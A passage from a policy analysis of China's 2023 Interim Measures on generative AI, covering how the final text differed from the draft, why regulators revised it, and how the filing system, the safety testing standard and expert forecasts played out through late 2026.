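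The legal risk of using scraped data changed much less. The Library of Congress' *China*, a July 2023 summary of the final rules, reports that the CAC removed the language making providers responsible for the legitimacy of their data sources. That sentence is gone, but Article 7 still requires "data and foundational models that have lawful sources". Including models widens the duty, because a company that builds on somebody else's model now has to consider where that model came from. The article also keeps the draft's rule on personal information, and its copyright clause is as circular as the one Daum had criticised.

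Toner's objection about APIs made no visible difference. Article 22 defines providers to include companies that offer generative AI "through programmable interfaces", and Conventus Law (2023) interprets it the same way. Article 9 makes providers responsible as "producers of online information content", a term from CAC rules of 2019. Sun and Zeng found this a little clearer than the draft's undefined wording but still an awkward fit, because the earlier rules were meant for people who write or publish content themselves, whereas a model produces text when a user asks for it.

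Providers must now sign service agreements with registered users, and Article 22 counts organisations as users. A model company and the maker of a homework app could therefore use such an agreement to divide liability between them. Sun and Zeng doubt that a provider could shift all its liability, since Article 9 makes the provider responsible whatever the contract says.

### Assessments, privacy and penalties

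Article 17 limits the security assessment and algorithm filing to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Seven Chinese scholars had specifically asked for the assessment to apply only to services that actually have these properties, as Sun and Zeng reported in June. The limit also eased Seaton Huang's concern about costs, at least for services outside the category.

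Nobody seems to have counted those services, and the article sets no threshold, such as a number of users. A tool for making phone wallpaper would probably fall outside the category. A general chatbot is harder to place, because a private conversation with a machine is not much like the forums and chat rooms that the 2018 rules cover, but the category is loose enough for officials to include chatbots if they wish. Jia and Wang (2023) noticed in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* that Article 17 no longer says providers must complete both steps before launch. This makes little practical difference, because the older rules still require the security assessment before launch.

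The July Measures dropped the draft's real-name clause, but the Cybersecurity Law, which the clause had invoked, stayed in force, and the deep synthesis rules still required providers to verify users' identities. Jia and Wang's inference that people could now, technically, use the services anonymously therefore doesn't follow. Duan and colleagues warned that companies might still have to verify identities under other rules. They suggested that the CAC dropped the clause because people used these services mainly for chatting rather than publishing, and because a company behind an API may have no way to check who the final user is.

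The other privacy changes went in both directions:

- **Profiling:** The ban is gone. Sun and Zeng think providers now have more freedom to build profiles from what users type, though the Personal Information Protection Law still applies.
- **Sharing:** The draft forbade passing users' inputs to others unless another law allowed it. The final text forbids doing so "illegally", which Duan and colleagues take to permit sharing with the user's consent.
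- **Collection:** Providers may not collect unnecessary personal information, a rule the draft didn't have.
- **Requests:** People can now ask to see and copy their information as well as correct or delete it. The draft's option of masking has gone.

The revision therefore left open Meinhardt's question of how a company can delete someone's details from a trained model, and the text no longer mentions the most practical answer. But it did settle who receives information about training data. Article 19 requires providers to explain the data's source, scale and type to officials during an inspection, and the officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Sun and Zeng say providers must hand over the actual data and algorithms, but the text requires only an explanation and "necessary technical, data, and other supports".

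The penalties also changed less than it seemed. The CAC deleted only the fine and the power to terminate a service, both meant for violations that no other law punished. Article 21 still lets regulators suspend a service and apply the penalties, including fines, in the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

### Why the CAC changed the text

The CAC published a Q&A with the rules, in which it gave three reasons for making them. The first was to carry out instructions from Xi Jinping, who had told the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, to value the development of artificial general intelligence, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. The second was to promote healthy development while dealing with harms such as false information and bias, and the third was to implement existing laws. The CAC did not mention the April draft or the comments on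 it, so every explanation of the revision comes from outside observers.

Most of them give some credit to the comments. According to Sun and Zeng, the views of companies including Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk appear to have influenced the final text, along with those of research institutes linked to the industry ministry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the pushback as unprecedented. Scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, while large companies, Baidu in particular, lobbied quietly for similar ones. The final Article 17 does what the seven scholars asked, which is good evidence for this explanation but not proof, since officials may have reached the same solution themselves. Brussee adds that the CAC never publishes the comments it receives and may keep negotiating in private during the comment period.

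A second explanation is that other parts of the government wanted a different balance. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, signed directly after the CAC, and the Carnegie Endowment treats the order of signatures as a measure of influence. The China Project expected the science ministry to act as a counterweight to the CAC. But joint signature was not new, since the CAC had also drafted the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis alone and issued them with other agencies (Sheehan 2024, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*). Those co-signers were the industry and police ministries and, for recommendation algorithms, the market regulator. The planning commission and the ministries of science and education were new co-signers, and all three have more interest in developing AI than in policing content.

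Brussee tested the bureaucratic explanation by comparing the draft and final versions of 25 CAC documents. Documents with more issuing agencies tended to change more. The correlation between the number of agencies and the similarity of the two versions was −0.25 on one measure and −0.38 on another, and it became stronger when he removed a cybersecurity rule that had 13 co-issuers and barely changed. The Interim Measures were the second most heavily amended document in the CAC's history and had the second-highest number of issuers. With only 25 cases, one extreme example can affect the correlation considerably, and Brussee doesn't claim to have established a cause. The CAC might have brought in the economic agencies because it had already decided to change course.

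The third explanation is a wider shift towards supporting technology companies. Ye (2023), in *China says generative AI rules to apply only to products for the public*, noted that the final rules came after the authorities had signalled the end of their long crackdown on the industry. The Carnegie Endowment also points to the weak economy, which grew 3.1 per cent in 2022. MERICS's *China's censors back down on generative AI* emphasises competition with the United States, whose export controls of October 2022 had made it harder for Chinese companies to buy advanced chips. These pressures help explain why senior officials would listen to companies. On their own, they can't explain the revision, because they already existed in April, when the CAC published the strict version.

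Xi's remark to the Politburo on April 28 is a more likely explanation for the softer text than the July 12 meeting that Jia and Wang linked to it. Xi spoke in the middle of the comment period, before the CAC approved the measures on May 23. The July meeting, at which Premier Li Qiang encouraged internet companies, took place two days after the agencies had signed the measures, too late to change the text.

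The most likely account combines all three. The economy and competition with the United States had made Party leaders more cautious about restricting AI, Xi's remark gave the CAC a political reason to reconsider, and companies and scholars suggested many of the specific changes. The other agencies' influence is harder to judge. If the CAC published the same text in July that it had approved in May, the other agencies had at most 13 days after the comment period to influence it, beyond any earlier input. If they obtained changes in June, their influence was probably greater, but the CAC has not published the May version.

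## How the rules worked and how the predictions fared, 2023 to 2026

Companies began opening their chatbots to the Chinese public two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. Baidu released Ernie Bot to everyone on August 31, 2023, and eleven companies had reportedly won approval by September 4. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total was 1,245 on October 31, 2026, according to a November 20 notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

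A second list covers applications that call an already filed model through an API. Their makers register with a local cyberspace office and must tell users which model the application uses. This list grew from 435 entries at the end of 2025 to 955 by October 31, 2026. Both lists contain only successful applicants, so nobody outside the government can tell how many failed.

The November notice cites the Interim Measures as the basis for all this work. The CAC appears not to have amended the Measures in the more than three years they have been in force. The technical standards under them have changed, however, and those standards determine much of what a company has to do.

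### How Articles 4 and 7 became tests

The Interim Measures call for "effective measures" on accuracy and data quality but don't define them. A national standards committee, TC260, filled in the details in a technical document of February 29, 2024. SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, links the document to the security assessment in Article 17. A revised version became a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft it.

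| Subject of the test | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | At least 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
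| The model's answers | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At most 5% refused |

The two refusal thresholds come from the 2024 document, translated by CSET, Toner's research centre at Georgetown. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, gives the same 95 per cent figure for the final standard.

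An answer fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and nine under discrimination, and the rest include copyright infringement, defamation and invasion of privacy. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. A company therefore can't pass by having its model refuse everything about China, which Huang and Curl had feared some would do.

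The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's output before any filter has blocked or changed it, so a badly trained model cannot pass by relying on a blocklist alone. Companies still need a blocklist of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

The standard sets no separate pass mark for accuracy. It calls for technical measures to bring answers closer to scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception", and treats gross errors as a risk only in sensitive services such as medical information. A general chatbot could pass despite getting many dates and sums wrong, but not if it often gave prohibited answers about separatism.

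Formally the standard is only a recommendation, and companies run the tests themselves. But officials also get access to a model before launch and run their own tests, according to Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a ChinaTalk explainer based on the May 2024 draft. This supports Sheehan's view that the process works more like licensing than registration. NetEase says provincial offices often want better scores than the standard requires, and it advises companies to show a refusal rate of 97 per cent and prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has some reason to recommend caution.

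The data rules are harder to enforce. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that officials would struggle to check where training data came from and whether it infringed copyright, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing said companies could conceal non-compliant data. An official can learn a good deal about a chatbot's political answers by questioning it for an afternoon, but inspecting trillions of words of training text is much harder, so the output tests probably constrain companies more.

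### Toner's data shortage

Toner thought that Chinese developers would most likely struggle to assemble enough data to keep pace with foreign competitors, but that has not happened. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. By comparison, Meta used roughly 15 trillion for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. These are the companies' own figures and don't measure data quality, but they suggest that Chinese developers did not face a severe shortage.

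The models did well too. Deng and Dai point out in *Shape of China's AI regulations and prospects* that in early 2025 DeepSeek overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in Apple's store in both China and the United States. A government spokesman quoted by IT Home, a Chinese technology site, said that by July 2026 DeepSeek and Moonshot had released models with about a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones, but a severe data shortage would have left them much further behind.

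Her forecast failed, but the rule it was based on never took effect. The CAC softened the rule in July, and the later standard allows some bad material in every source. Nobody can tell what would have happened if officials had enforced the April version.

Training data was still a problem. Bit Wise reports that developers already had trouble finding good material, and in April 2024 Alibaba asked regulators to loosen control of training data and restrict output more instead. Some companies may also have used distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs, as a substitute. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025, but it is disputed how much the practice has helped Chinese developers. If it helped a great deal, Toner may have been partly right about the shortage but wrong about how much it would matter.

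The outcome she thought less likely, that strict rules would give China better filtering tools, can't be judged. The standard makes companies filter, but there is no good evidence that their filters are better than foreign ones or that the filters improved the models.

### Political answers and their cost

Triolo correctly predicted the methods companies would use to make their models politically acceptable: the choice of data, human feedback and guardrails. Companies following the standard now have to filter their data, prepare a set of safety examples for fine-tuning, and monitor what users type.

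The effect on answers is large. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and abroad, in both Chinese and English. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of them and Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 per cent. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. A model can refuse only about a third of these questions and still pass the 95 per cent test, because that test uses only questions that the company itself has listed for refusal.

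Some of this could have come from censored text on the Chinese internet, even without any rule about AI. Deliberate training is a likelier explanation for much of it, though, because the gap between Chinese and foreign models persisted in English. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body and not a neutral judge, studied slanted answers instead of refusals. It found that answers from DeepSeek's models contained four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as those from the American models it tested.

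The Interim Measures and their tests probably explain much of this, but not all of it. Ernie Bot was already refusing questions about Xi Jinping in the spring of 2023, when only the older content rules applied.

Triolo was less accurate on two other points. He thought the rules would at first serve mainly as a deterrent, but within weeks of their taking effect, regulators were using them to decide which chatbots could open to the public. He also worried that heavy guardrails would make answers dull and drive users away, but China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, up 141.7 per cent in a year, according to China Daily's *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (2026).

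Seaton Huang correctly predicted that companies would need extra staff and software, and in this case the rules are plainly the cause. A provider has to train and test its annotators, have a person review every safety example, employ monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service, and update its question banks every month. NetEase now sells help with these tasks, much as Huang said QiAnXin was preparing to do, and a NetEase subsidiary helped draft the standard. How much companies spend is unknown, but the expense has evidently not stopped hundreds of them from entering the market.

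### Accuracy and privacy

Chen's forecast can't be judged, because he made it conditional on an unrevised accuracy requirement and the CAC revised it.

Meinhardt wrote that the draft would enable the authorities to shut services down quickly over privacy violations. The authorities have that power, but no major Chinese chatbot appears to have closed in China for this reason. This doesn't refute her forecast, which was about what officials would be able to do. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the CAC reported action against more than 3,500 products. Its main targets included unregistered services and tools for making fake nude pictures, some of which also involve privacy. The best-known privacy actions against a Chinese chatbot took place abroad, when Italy blocked DeepSeek in January 2025 and South Korea suspended new downloads the next month.

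The standard answers one of her questions about training data. In CSET's translation, the requirement is to obtain people's consent "and" comply with other circumstances in law, but the test for it accepts consent "or" those circumstances. The "or" wording fits the Interim Measures, so companies can still rely on legal grounds other than consent. In a requirement she had not predicted, providers must also let users opt out of training on what they type, for example through a menu option no more than four clicks from the main screen.

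### Who answers for an API

Toner also expected trouble from making API companies responsible for all output. The final text kept that approach, and DigiChina returned to the problem in August 2023 with a second forum, *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*, on a draft law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Contributor Qiheng Chen noted that the Interim Measures "group upstream and downstream players together as service providers". Their draft would have put most duties on the company selling the finished product, and required the model's developer to help that company explain the algorithm and assess the risks.

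The CAC has since moved partly in that direction without changing the text. A company that offers its own model goes through the national filing, while one that only calls a filed model needs a local registration. The maker of a homework app built on a filed model doesn't have to repeat all the work of the model's developer.

An early court case also treated the two differently. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court heard a claim against a website whose AI drawing tool had produced pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The tool ran on another company's model. The court held the website responsible as a provider under the Interim Measures and awarded 10,000 yuan, but refused to order it to remove Ultraman from the training data because the website had not trained the model.

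The difficulty Toner described was real, and officials and judges have found partial ways around it. One case, in which the client was the defendant, cannot show whether model companies are often held responsible for their clients' mistakes. But the growth of the second list to 955 applications suggests that the rule has not deterred companies from selling access to their models.

### Chatbots, cars and offices

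Creemers expected Chinese generative AI to develop mainly as task-specific products. He was wrong about what the public would use. DeepSeek's app, which topped the charts in 2025, is a general chatbot, the kind of product he thought would matter less in China. The figure of 602 million users is weaker evidence against his prediction because it doesn't separate people who talk to a chatbot from those who use an AI feature inside another product.

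He was more accurate about government policy. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that officials plan to extend the "AI Plus" programme, which promotes AI across industries, through the 2026–30 five-year plan. But he wrongly expected the industrial kind of product to crowd out the other, and China got both. The rules did little to hold back chatbots once the CAC began approving them, and industrial policy explains the push into factories and hospitals better than the Interim Measures do.

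Haluza's forecast about business software is harder to test. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that the city's leading AI companies had served more than 30,000 institutions by January 2026. The city also claimed 1.439 billion registered users for its models, which is more than China's population, so it must have counted many people more than once. Neither number measures how much companies spend on subscription software, the market Haluza thought AI would open up. Many business tools are also missing from the CAC's lists, because tools not offered to the public are exempt. Demand for these tools would probably have grown even without the exemption, since companies elsewhere were buying them too.

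### More rules, and still no AI law

Sheehan's forecast has held up best. He expected the CAC to keep writing rules for particular applications and to reuse its existing tools. Shi (2026), in *China and Asia Pacific*, lists three sets of rules that followed the Interim Measures, covering labelling, ethics reviews and "personified" services such as AI companions.

The labelling rules took effect on September 1, 2025. They require visible labels on AI-generated content that might mislead people, and hidden marks in the file's metadata so that platforms can detect it. The rules on AI companions had followed by April 2026. That month, Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) judged in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey for the law firm Han Kun, that the regulatory system had basically taken shape. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures had contained a general duty to guard against addiction, which the Interim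 Measures narrowed to minors. In December 2025, the CAC returned to the problem for AI companions, the product where it seemed most serious, with a draft that told providers to warn users against excessive use and step in if they showed signs of addiction.

The CAC also reused its tools. The 133 services that completed the generative AI filing in September and October 2026 included one human-like companion and three that run on a phone. It is less clear whether Sheehan was right about speed. The deep synthesis rules took ten months from draft to adoption, the Interim Measures three, the labelling rules six and the companion rules about four. Everything since 2022 has been quicker than the deep synthesis rules, but the CAC has not become steadily faster.

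The CAC may also be moving toward a broader approach. In July 2026 it published a draft revision of the general rules for internet services, open for comment until August 2. According to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, the draft has 94 articles and a new section on AI, which would cover labelling, recommendation algorithms and the response to serious AI safety risks. The CAC has so far mostly handled these subjects in separate rules.

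A general AI law would go further, and China has been working on one since 2023. The scholars' draft that DigiChina discussed that August proposed a "negative list" of risky activities that would need a government permit, while everything else would need only a filing. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which led the translation, thought the balance between safety and innovation would depend on what went on the list. Mingli Shi argued that the proposed National AI Office, which was meant to end the rivalry between regulators, would fail unless it got real powers and other agencies lost some of theirs.

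Webster warned in his introduction that such projects can stall. Scholars had written a draft privacy law in 2005, but the government let the work lapse for years, and little of their text survived in the law that took effect in 2021. His caution was justified. China still had no national AI law on November 4, 2026, when Caixin reported that the planning commission had promised to speed one up. The commission had made a similar promise in July, and scholars at Zhejiang University had published their own proposal for an AI law in October. Two days after Caixin's report, the national legislature adopted laws on cross-border corruption, Antarctica and other subjects, and ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). It did not adopt an AI law.
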